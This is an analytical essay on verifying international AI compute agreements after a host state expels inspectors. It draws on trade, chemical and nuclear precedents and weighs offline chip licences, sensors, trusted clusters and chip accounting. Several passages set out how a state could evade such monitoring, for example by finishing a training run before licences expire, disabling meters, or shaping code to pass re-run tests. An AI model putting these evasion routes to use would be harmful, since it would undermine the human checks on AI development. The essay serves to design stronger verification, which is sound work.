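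A separate memo set the deadlines, according to a summary by Thompson Hine, an American law firm. If a buyer's government has prevented a check for 60 days, US officials put the buyer on the Unverified List, then begin a second 60-day process that can move it to the Entity List. Suppliers shipping to a company on the Unverified List cannot use licence exemptions, and must get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no licence. The Entity List is more serious, because suppliers need a licence for whatever goods the company's entry covers, and the US government can refuse it.

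The bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on 7 October 2022, including the memory-chip maker YMTC and several universities. For those already on the list, the second clock started the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that officials later removed 27 entities after verifying them. In December 2022 the bureau moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. The threat gave Russia little reason to cooperate because, unlike China, it had already lost most of its American technology through the export controls that followed its invasion of Ukraine. China still had a great deal to lose.

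These consequences can fall on companies that have done nothing wrong. Under the regulation, a company may pose a risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's top enforcement official, defended the policy as a way to stop buyers from diverting technology, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). A blameless company has a strong reason to lobby its government to allow a visit, which is probably part of how the policy works, but a company with no political influence can only wait.

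The committee that manages the Entity List adds a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. A single department can therefore keep a company listed after its government has given in, which weakens the government's reason to do so. Under a default rule for AI, the consequences of refusal should end as automatically as they begin, for example on the day that inspectors complete the overdue visit.

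The American policy is also less automatic than its deadlines suggest. The regulation allows officials to list a party for obstruction but does not require it, and they can withdraw a memo if it complicates a trade negotiation. Negotiators who want a dependable rule should put the deadlines in the treaty.

### Deciding without the missing evidence

After auditing firms began leaving Xinjiang in 2020, importers had no independent factory checks. Congress then passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022 and presumes that anything made wholly or partly in the region involved forced labour. An importer can overturn the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", which is very hard to collect where independent auditors will not work. In practice the law is almost a ban, and most importers who want their goods released try to prove that nothing in them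 came from Xinjiang.

The presumption keeps goods out without anyone inspecting a factory, but it hasn't brought the auditors back. A Xinjiang factory that uses no forced labour has almost no way to clear itself. Manufacturers can also sell goods containing Xinjiang materials to other countries and reserve goods without them for American customers. China has punished organisations that help importers comply, including Verité and Altana.

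The audit law probably did better than the import law because China could end the threat by opening some files. Independent inspections in Xinjiang might confirm an accusation that the government has committed serious crimes, and the import law promises no relief in return for allowing inspections. A presumption of this kind can protect an importing country, but it's a poor way to regain access for inspectors.

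Trade authorities have a more flexible method. When a company sells goods abroad for less than it charges at home, the importing country can impose an anti-dumping duty to make up the difference. Its officials send the company a questionnaire and may ask to visit to check the answers. The company can decline, and its government can object to the visit. If either happens, WTO rules let the authority decide using the "facts available", which often means figures from the company's competitors.

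Suppose an exporter sells a machine abroad for $80 and says it charges $84 at home. If officials can verify this, the duty is 5% of the export price. If the exporter turns them away, they may use a rival's estimate that the home price is $120, which gives a duty of 50%. The exporter can avoid the higher duty by letting officials check its records, so an honest exporter usually has good reason to cooperate.

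The method is prone to bias because the authority that picks the facts belongs to the country whose producers are complaining. Under WTO rules, officials should use second-hand information with "special circumspection" and check it against independent sources where they can. An exporting country can also challenge the decision before a WTO panel, though appeals have been stalled since 2019 for lack of judges.

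An AI verifier could apply the same idea to its accounts. If inspectors could not find 1,000 of the 20,000 chips at the data centre, the verifier could assume that the missing chips were H100s training a model at full speed. A thousand H100s perform about 10^24 operations in a month, which is the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow for any training run. The host state would then have to produce the chips, show disposal records, or accept that it had used up an allowance. The verifier would not have to say that a secret training run had taken place, but it would need a verified baseline.

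### Rules that wait for a vote or an accuser

Nuclear cases move slowly because governments have to vote at several stages. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for them and no permanent member vetoes them. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and referred it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant became public.

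The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If one of the parties complained of serious non-performance, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and the rule could not make every government enforce them.

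The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires a vote to block an inspection rather than to approve one. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host state may limit what inspectors see through managed access, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. No state has ever used this right to demand an inspection, although it is one of the strongest in any treaty.

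A member government still has to make the accusation, and it may have to reveal how its intelligence agencies learned about the site. It also risks looking foolish and making the suspect look innocent if inspectors find nothing. Every member benefits when a violation comes to light, but the accuser takes most of these risks, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act.

An accuser is in a worse position when the suspect has a powerful protector, which can cut trade or aid to the accuser and block any punishment of the suspect. Even a correct accusation may then achieve nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. Syria fits, since Russia defended Assad's government throughout. But no state has demanded a challenge inspection of a country without a protector either, so protectors can't fully explain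 why the inspections go unused.

The great powers would be the most likely suspects under an AI agreement. A smaller country that accused China or the United States would be accusing one of its largest trading partners. China and the United States would be more willing to accuse each other, but they might also hold back to protect a trade deal or a summit.

### Inspections and penalties in the draft AI agreement

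The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets much shorter deadlines than the chemical and nuclear treaties. A dispute would go through these steps:

1. A party tells another about its concern. The other must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the concerned party can ask for a challenge inspection.
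3. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, decides by consensus.
4. The host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search any people and vehicles that leave it.
5. A team acceptable to both the host state and the accuser carries out the inspection, and reports only what is relevant to the agreement.

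No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls *Protective Actions*, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes.

The third step is the weak point. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. In their version, an inspection can't start until the Council agrees to it. China and the United States could therefore each block any inspection on its own territory. If the host state approved an inspection and then let the 24 hours run out, the penalties would still depend on a Council in which it had a vote.

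Adopting the convention's rule would fix much of this. A request would go ahead unless the Council voted it down, which the suspected state could not do alone. The limit of 20 inspections a year would already restrain a party that wanted to use them to harass another. The host state's right to approve the team needs a limit too, such as the OPCW's rule against rejecting inspectors once a visit is announced.

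The draft lets a party take Protective Actions on its own if there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The Council reviews the actions afterwards. The party should normally try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, and other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to recognise. But a refusal may not count as credible evidence, and the strikes on Iran show that an attack can end the inspections that remain.

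The draft's one genuine default rule requires an operator to switch off a data centre's chips if the draft's technical body decides that the available methods cannot show the chips are doing only permitted work, even if nobody has proved a violation. The operator of the 20,000-chip data centre would lose its whole business until monitoring resumed, which is a strong reason to keep the inspectors. But the rule is hard to enforce once a state has expelled them, because the verifier needs inspectors or trusted equipment to confirm that the chips are off. Offline licences could solve this problem if engineers can make them secure enough.

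A milder consequence could come from the draft's trade rules. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to countries outside the agreement. The parties could decide to treat a state that refuses access for, say, 14 days as a non-member for chip purchases until inspectors get in. Companies in other member countries would then stop deliveries without waiting for the Council to call the state a violator. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also bar outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet, which would give the rule a second stage.

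A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that these barriers to withdrawal are difficult to maintain in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

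### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would remove the need for one government to accuse another. They propose a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, as well as technical readings that operators volunteer. An unusual pattern in a country's computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. If a data centre that reported 10 MW of use began drawing 16 MW, the inspectorate would send a team. It would also make routine visits to the most important sites, which carry no accusation.

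How sensitive the triggers should be remains an open question. Suppose the network checks 500 data centres in one country every month. If 1% of the checks on law-abiding sites give a false alarm, the network will order about 60 needless inspections a year, while the draft agreement's limit is 20. Staying below that limit would require a false alarm rate under about 0.33%. A system set to raise so few false alarms would miss smaller violations, and a host state that knew the threshold could stay just below it.

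A less demanding first step than inspection would reduce this problem. The operator could be required to explain an anomaly within five days, with an inspection only if the explanation fails or never arrives. Because the host state supplies much of the data, it could avoid every alarm by switching off the meters. The rule should therefore treat missing data as an anomaly after a fixed time for repairs.

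With an automatic trigger, governments would still disagree about thresholds, but they could settle them before anyone was under suspicion, and nobody would later have to offend a great power by naming it as a suspect. But if that power ignored the trigger, somebody would still have to punish it, so the trigger achieves little unless the consequence is automatic too.

Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would also not require anyone to make an accusation. The US government would pick chips at random from a register of exports, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A missing, late or damaged chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

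A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If 1,000 of 20,000 chips have disappeared, each randomly chosen chip has a 5% chance of being missing. The chance that 60 requests include at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The government could lend the owner replacements while it examined the originals. But it would need secure storage and trained staff abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology. An AI agreement would also need collection points that would stay open if relations between the two governments broke down, perhaps in a third country's embassy.

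### When a state would rather pay

A default rule works only if the host state would lose something it values more than its secrecy. China valued access to American investors enough to open its audit files. But a government might value frontier AI far more than a stock-exchange listing, and the secrets in an AI laboratory are more sensitive than those in most audit papers. The audit case therefore shows that a deadline can change China's behaviour, but it doesn't show that a deadline would persuade China to open an AI laboratory.

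Withholding AI chips would do little to a data centre that already has them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% failed and had to be replaced each year. At that rate, the 20,000-chip data centre would need only about 90 new chips a year, which it could easily stockpile. An embargo mainly stops a state from expanding and from buying better chips. This is a serious loss for a government that expects a long competition, but a small one if the government thinks its next training run will win it.

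Existing export controls also weaken the threat, because the United States cannot punish a refusal by withholding chips it already refuses to sell. Its decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers gives it something to take away, though critics of those sales would say the chips themselves are the danger. Under the draft agreement, members get chips in return for monitoring, so a refusing state would have a benefit to lose.

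That benefit will shrink as China makes more of its own chips. An embargo halves the growth in a country's computing power if it buys half of its new chips abroad, but cuts that growth by only 5% if it buys a twentieth. The verifier could instead restrict access to chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory or foreign customers for the country's AI services, but China may become self-sufficient in some of these too.

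Negotiators can respond by requiring collateral in advance. Scher and colleagues mention that parties could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. The same arrangement could cover refusals. For example, China might keep a tenth of its chips in a neutral country, use them normally over a network, and lose the connection if it shut inspectors out. Losing access to them would hurt China even if it made all its own chips. The arrangement would require a neutral country that could resist pressure from both sides, and a way to keep the owner from sabotaging the chips remotely.

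Retaliation is a more immediate danger. In September 2025 the United States made its Entity List restrictions apply automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China had other grievances too, but in November, after the American rule had been in force for about six weeks, both governments suspended their measures for a year.

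The United States had imposed that rule on its own. A host state would find it harder to object to a consequence it had accepted in a treaty and could use against others. China belongs to the WTO, and its own trade authorities decide cases on the facts available. The draft agreement's promise not to retaliate covers Protective Actions, and negotiators could extend it to default rules. They could also make the first consequence small and easy to reverse, so that a government has less reason to start a trade war over it. But two large economies can always break such a promise, and each will know that the other may prefer to suspend the rule.

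The hardest case is a refusal by the United States. If it turned away Chinese inspectors, China could not cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control other essential parts of the supply chain, but they depend on American protection and would be very reluctant to enforce a treaty against the United States. A rule that withheld only chips would therefore bind China but barely constrain the United States, so China would have little reason to agree to it.

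The agreement could specify that China will withhold rare earths if the United States refuses inspectors, just as it specifies that chips will be withheld if China refuses inspectors. The events of 2025 suggest that withholding rare earths hurts the United States. The agreement could also release China from some of its own limits for as long as the United States kept inspectors out. That consequence would not depend on a supplier or a vote, and China would have strong reason to carry it out. But it would allow more of the AI development that the agreement is meant to restrain, and it would put other countries at risk even though they had not refused inspectors.

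Chips held in a neutral country would put pressure on both sides without this drawback. The United States would have to place enough of its own computing power there for the loss to matter, even though its companies want every chip they can get. It might agree if this were the only way to get inspectors into Chinese laboratories and if it expected to still need them there after losing its lead in chips.

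## Comparing AI verification designs after inspectors are expelled

A penalty agreed in advance can still take effect after the violation is over. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could complete a run of that size in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If the host state expels the inspectors and starts the run the same day, a rule with two 60-day deadlines, like the American policy on blocked export checks, would impose the full penalty after 120 days. The site could have completed the run four times by then. The threat of the penalty might have deterred the host state beforehand, but the penalty would come too late to stop the run. A seven-day offline licence would stop the chips after about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the way through the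 run.

The time a site needs depends heavily on the number of chips and the threshold:

| Chips at the site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |

With 500,000 chips, the host state could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP before a seven-day licence expired. The verifier would have to shorten the licences as the site grew, or divide a fixed allowance of operations among the chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that 100,000 chips would exceed in about seven hours. No committee could respond that quickly, so an agreement with such a low limit must prevent large clusters from running unsupervised at all.

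The host state could also start the run before expelling the inspectors. If it had already completed a little over three-quarters of the run disguised as permitted work, it could finish the rest under a seven-day licence.

### How long other governments have to respond

A response can still be useful after a training run ends, because finishing the run does not by itself give the host state a lasting lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so it takes only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Detection after ten months would therefore be soon enough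 if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, but too late if it resumed a year in. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

In this model, an open expulsion is easier to respond to than a secret violation because nobody has to detect it. The other government could restart its own programme within weeks, but that would abandon the restraint the agreement was meant to secure. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries hold back and 40% if both race.

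More chips also shorten the violation. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the site grew at that rate, the 29-day run would take about a week after one year and less than two days after two, so deadlines that suit the first year of an agreement could be useless by the third.

Notice periods for withdrawal don't solve this problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. That would give the remaining members time to respond if a country outside the agreement had started building. But a state that expels inspectors without formally withdrawing gives no notice, and it already has its data centres. Negotiators could make an expulsion count as the start of withdrawal. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the state would then have to give up its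 large chip clusters, and would remain subject to Protective Actions even after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Five designs before and after an expulsion

The table compares five designs at the 100,000-chip site. It assumes that all inspectors leave and the host state keeps the chips running as long as it can.

| Design | What the verifier knows the day before | The day after | Three months later | What would restore confidence |
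| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-lab inspection | Which projects are running, who works on them and what the largest jobs are for | The same, but a day out of date | That the site could have completed three forbidden runs | Access to the missing logs, plus interviews and outside records to check them against |
| Continuous sensors, with inspections as backup | How much work the chips did and whether it fits the declarations | That the signals have stopped, or readings that nobody can check on site | Unconfirmed readings if the sensors stayed on, otherwise nothing new | Inspection of the wiring and seals, then random checks of stored data |
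| Jointly secured data centre | Whether samples of declared work are genuine | The results of past tests | Nothing about new work | Tests on records from the gap, plus independent evidence of how much the chips did |
| Chip accounting with outside observation | How many chips are at declared sites, and roughly how many the country has | Almost the same | The most that the known chips could have done, and roughly how many new ones arrived from abroad | A recount, with disposal records for missing chips |
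| Offline licences | Which chips have licences and when these expire | How much longer the chips can run | That the chips have stopped or slowed down, unless someone has broken the lock | Examination of the chips for tampering before the verifier issues new licences |

Whole-lab inspection gives the verifier the most information of any design, but expelling the inspectors also cuts that information off most completely, because satellites cannot check the finer rules, such as limits on unattended AI agents. The inspectors' last report would still be useful for a few weeks, because it would show which large runs were about to start. Before an expulsion, inspectors could also send hashes of the company's logs abroad every night, so that the host state could not later rewrite those logs unnoticed.

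The value of continuous sensors after an expulsion depends largely on whether the host state leaves them on. A government that expelled inspectors over an unrelated dispute would have a good reason to leave them on. With the network taps described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a compliant state could keep collecting evidence of its compliance while inspectors were away, and inspectors could later test that evidence against the hashes. On their return, they would still have to check that nobody had routed traffic around the taps. Leaving the taps on would reveal few secrets, so switching them off would be more suspicious than refusing to readmit inspectors.

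Chip accounting is the design least affected by an expulsion, but it mainly helps detect secret data centres. A state that has expelled inspectors doesn't need one, because it can use the 100,000 chips it declared. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that existing proposals concentrate on controlling known facilities, which an expulsion undoes. They treat a complete shutdown of those facilities as a reliable last resort, but somebody has to be on site to carry it out. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds that outside monitoring can show the broad pattern of a country's investment in chips and power but does not reliably reveal what its computers are doing.

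The host state could switch the site off, which would offer some reassurance without admitting anyone. A data centre of this size gives off so much heat that infrared satellite images should show whether it has gone cold. Few governments would accept the cost of a shutdown for long, but a temporary one could allow time for talks.

Offline licences are the only design of the five that limits what the host state can do after it expels inspectors. RAND's version slows unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal performance rather than stopping them, so the site could perform another 2.9 × 10^24 operations between the end of a seven-day licence and the end of the third month. That is far below a limit of 10^26 but nearly three times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Finke distinguishes agreements in which states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure from those in which a violator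 mainly risks its reputation. The other four designs are the second kind unless negotiators add penalties. This comparison assumes that the chips have locks the host state can't break.

### Re-running samples in a jointly secured data centre

Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" in which a verifier can test secret work without taking it away. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers. The host state controls what leaves the building, for example by blocking radio signals and checking that staff don't carry out storage devices. A test would go as follows:

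1. The host state declares what its chips did, and sends the verifier hashes of the code, data and intermediate results.
2. The verifier picks parts of the declared work at random.
3. The host state loads the files for those parts, and the centre checks them against the hashes.
4. The centre repeats the computation and compares the outcome with the declared one.
5. Only an agreed answer leaves the building, such as whether the results matched.

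The working draft on network taps adds a way to use fast chips that the verifier doesn't trust. These chips receive the inputs but not the result that the host state declared, so they can't copy it. A much simpler device that the verifier trusts then compares their output with the declared result.

The centre's size limits what it can detect. With 1,000 chips, it could repeat 1% of what the 100,000-chip site does in the same time. If the host state divided a month's work into 1,000 equal parts, the centre could test ten. If a fifth of the parts were false because the chips had been doing other work, the chance of picking at least one false part would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If only 2% were false, the chance would be 18%, though a year of monthly tests would raise it to 91%. These figures assume that repeating a false part always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might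 design code and data to pass the test, and that researchers have not yet solved this problem.

The centre can test only what the host state submits. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore pairs it with monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, which would show whether the declarations cover everything the chips did. If the host state removes that hardware along with the inspectors, the centre can't show whether the declarations are complete. It might confirm that a submitted job was genuine, but the host state could have run the job months earlier or on other chips.

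The centre's location matters too. If it is in the host state, the police can close it on the day of the expulsion. If it is in the verifier's country, the host state has to send its most valuable secrets to a rival. A neutral country is the obvious compromise, because past results and the equipment would survive a break between the two governments. The host state could still stop sending work, and it would worry about files already at the centre. The agreement should let the host state erase those files, while the verifier keeps the hashes and the results.

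### Accounting for the missing months

Suppose inspectors return to the 100,000-chip site after 90 days. The chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. The host state says it used the chips to answer customers' queries and train small models, and hands over the records.

The inspectors need to confirm only enough operations that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, they have to account for about 68% of the site's capacity. This rises to 97% at 10^25 and 99.7% at 10^24, and the last figure is probably more than power readings and stored logs could support. The inspectors would also need a margin because chips can run more efficiently than expected. A high threshold makes it much easier to reconstruct the record after a gap in inspections, but it also permits more dangerous models.

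Before examining old records, the inspectors should get the chips switched off or under camera, so that the gap in monitoring stops growing. Then they can recount the chips and check the operator's logs against the electricity company's bills, which would show whether the site had been idle. They can test the rest of the record through interviews and by re-running samples of the work in a joint data centre. If 5 × 10^25 operations remained unexplained, the verifier could deduct them from the host state's future computing allowance, since the state might have saved a half-finished model to complete later.

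### Which layers fail together

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". If five independent layers each catch a violation half the time, about 3% of violations (0.5^5) escape detection. If a single expulsion order removes three of the five, 25% escape. The higher figure matters more for a state that plans to cheat, because it can choose when to expel the inspectors.

Expelling inspectors weakens five of the six layers together. Interviews stop at once, and so do the regular visits that protect whistleblowers. Network taps and analogue sensors lose the people who guard and inspect them. Both depend on trusted clusters to analyse their data, so the host state could disable both by closing one building. Security features inside the chips last longer, but unless the chips are tamper-proof, inspectors have to examine some of them for tampering. Baker and colleagues themselves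 say that only national intelligence may work without the host state's cooperation.

The claim that the layers are independent is more convincing for technical failures. A flaw in a chip's security doesn't help an engineer lie in an interview. The layers also strengthen one another, because a state needs people to defeat the hardware, and those people might reveal it. An expulsion weakens this advantage by leaving them fewer safe ways to do so. If the two surviving layers each caught 30% of violations instead of 50%, 49% would go undetected.

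Extra layers also can't make up for a task that none of them performs. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose whichever part of the scheme is easiest to evade, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Once inspectors and sensors are gone, that part is checking what declared chips are doing, and better ways of finding hidden chips would not improve that check.

Deterrence may require a lower chance of discovery than this suggests. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery before the follower catches up is enough to make cheating unattractive. If outside evidence had a 5% chance of exposing cheating each month, the invented figure used earlier, the total chance would be 46% over the 12 months available at the start of the pause. As the time available shrinks, the chance would fall to 36% after one year of the pause and 26% after two, which is below the 32%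 needed. A determined state might cheat even at a 32% chance of discovery, and it would succeed about two times in three.

Negotiators can keep the loss of one layer from ending the others by giving each a different legal and practical basis. Iran removed cameras in 2022 but left those that its safeguards agreement covered. An AI agreement could therefore place sensors under a separate treaty and have technicians from third countries maintain them. China might then expel American inspectors in a dispute with Washington and still let Brazilian technicians repair the power meters. A government set on cheating would probably expel everyone, but it would have to break several agreements to do so.

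All the layers still depend on some of the same things. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the promise of verification without trust, because the parties must still trust the initial chip declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. If the baseline omitted 50,000 chips, every later calculation would be wrong by the same amount, before and after an expulsion.

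### Answering an expulsion with export controls or sabotage

Supporters of whole-lab inspection would respond to an expulsion with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or covert cyberattacks. Expelling inspectors would be reason enough for the other government to act, even if it did not know what the laboratories were doing.

Export controls would hardly affect the 29-day run, because the site would probably lose fewer than 40 of its 100,000 chips to failure in that time. Sabotaging a chip or memory factory would also reduce only future supplies, and many of these factories serve both sides.

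A cyberattack could disrupt the training run, but probably only if the attacker had already broken into the site's systems. Such access is hard to use as a threat, because describing it convincingly would help the host state remove it. Outsiders also could not easily confirm that the attack had worked. Corrupting the training data might ruin the model, or it might produce a capable model that behaves unpredictably, which is one of the dangers an agreement is supposed to prevent.

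The threat of sabotage could also undermine inspections while they continue. Inspectors who read a company's code, messages and job records learn much of what a saboteur would want to know. American intelligence reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather this kind of information. If both governments threaten to respond to an expulsion with sabotage, each has more reason to suspect the other's inspectors of looking for targets.

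Escalation is the most serious risk. A government that discovered an attack on its data centre might not know whether it was a limited penalty or the start of a wider attack on its power grid and military networks. It might retaliate before finding out. The two countries would then be attacking each other's infrastructure with no inspectors on either side to calm suspicions. They might also struggle to bring the inspectors back, as the IAEA has in Iran.

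Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, is meant to make punishment faster and less violent. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, a country forced to abandon its data centres would destroy them itself, so nobody would need to bomb them. Both countries would then fall back on agreed reserves of chips. The same author cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

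One problem with this arrangement is delay. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that even a few days could be fatal, because by 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as when the pause began. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, this extra compute would make runaway AI improvement about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed. The violator could also copy its model elsewhere before losing its data centres.

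Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would carry out the punishment. The fear of retaliation that keeps states from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here discourage them from punishing a violation, since they would lose their own data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because enforcing the deal after an American violation would leave it further behind. Under the plan, it would have about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but its reserve would be only a tenth of the American one.

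Supporters of whole-lab inspection have therefore shown that expelling inspectors could hurt the state that does it, but not that the other side could stop a violation in time. Export controls might discourage a state that expects a long competition. Sabotage might work faster, but it is too unpredictable and dangerous to be the planned response. Letting licences expire or disconnecting chips held in a neutral country would be safer, because the host state would have agreed to these steps and would know how to reverse them.

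### A checklist for judging a proposal

1. **What would still work without the host state's consent?** Assume that it has expelled every inspector and unplugged every device. The division by Wasil and colleagues into methods that need access, special hardware or neither is a useful start. Then ask separately about declared and hidden sites, because a proposal may have a good answer for only one of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* illustrates a common tradeoff: inspectors could start checking where chips are immediately but need entry, while remote location checks need new chips or an added processor.

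2. **How quickly would the verifier notice a loss of access?** An expulsion is obvious, but a postponed repair or a silent sensor may not be. The proposal should say after how many days missing data counts as a refusal.

3. **Would the response take effect before the violation was complete?** Add the time needed to notice, decide and act, then compare the total with the time the largest site needs to reach the threshold. Someone should repeat the calculation at least once a year, as sites grow.

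4. **Which records would the verifier still have?** The proposal should list what leaves the country every day, and say who could open or erase the secret files left on site.

5. **Who would the inspectors leave behind?** Interpreters, drivers, technicians and informants may all be local citizens, so the verifier should know before a crisis whom it could help to get out.

6. **How would the inspectors return?** The agreement should fix who may approve their return, what they examine first, and how much of the missing period the host state has to explain. It should also say what happens if the explanation falls short. Without such rules, inspectors may have to negotiate each visit, as the IAEA did in Iran after June 2025, while the gap in their records grows.
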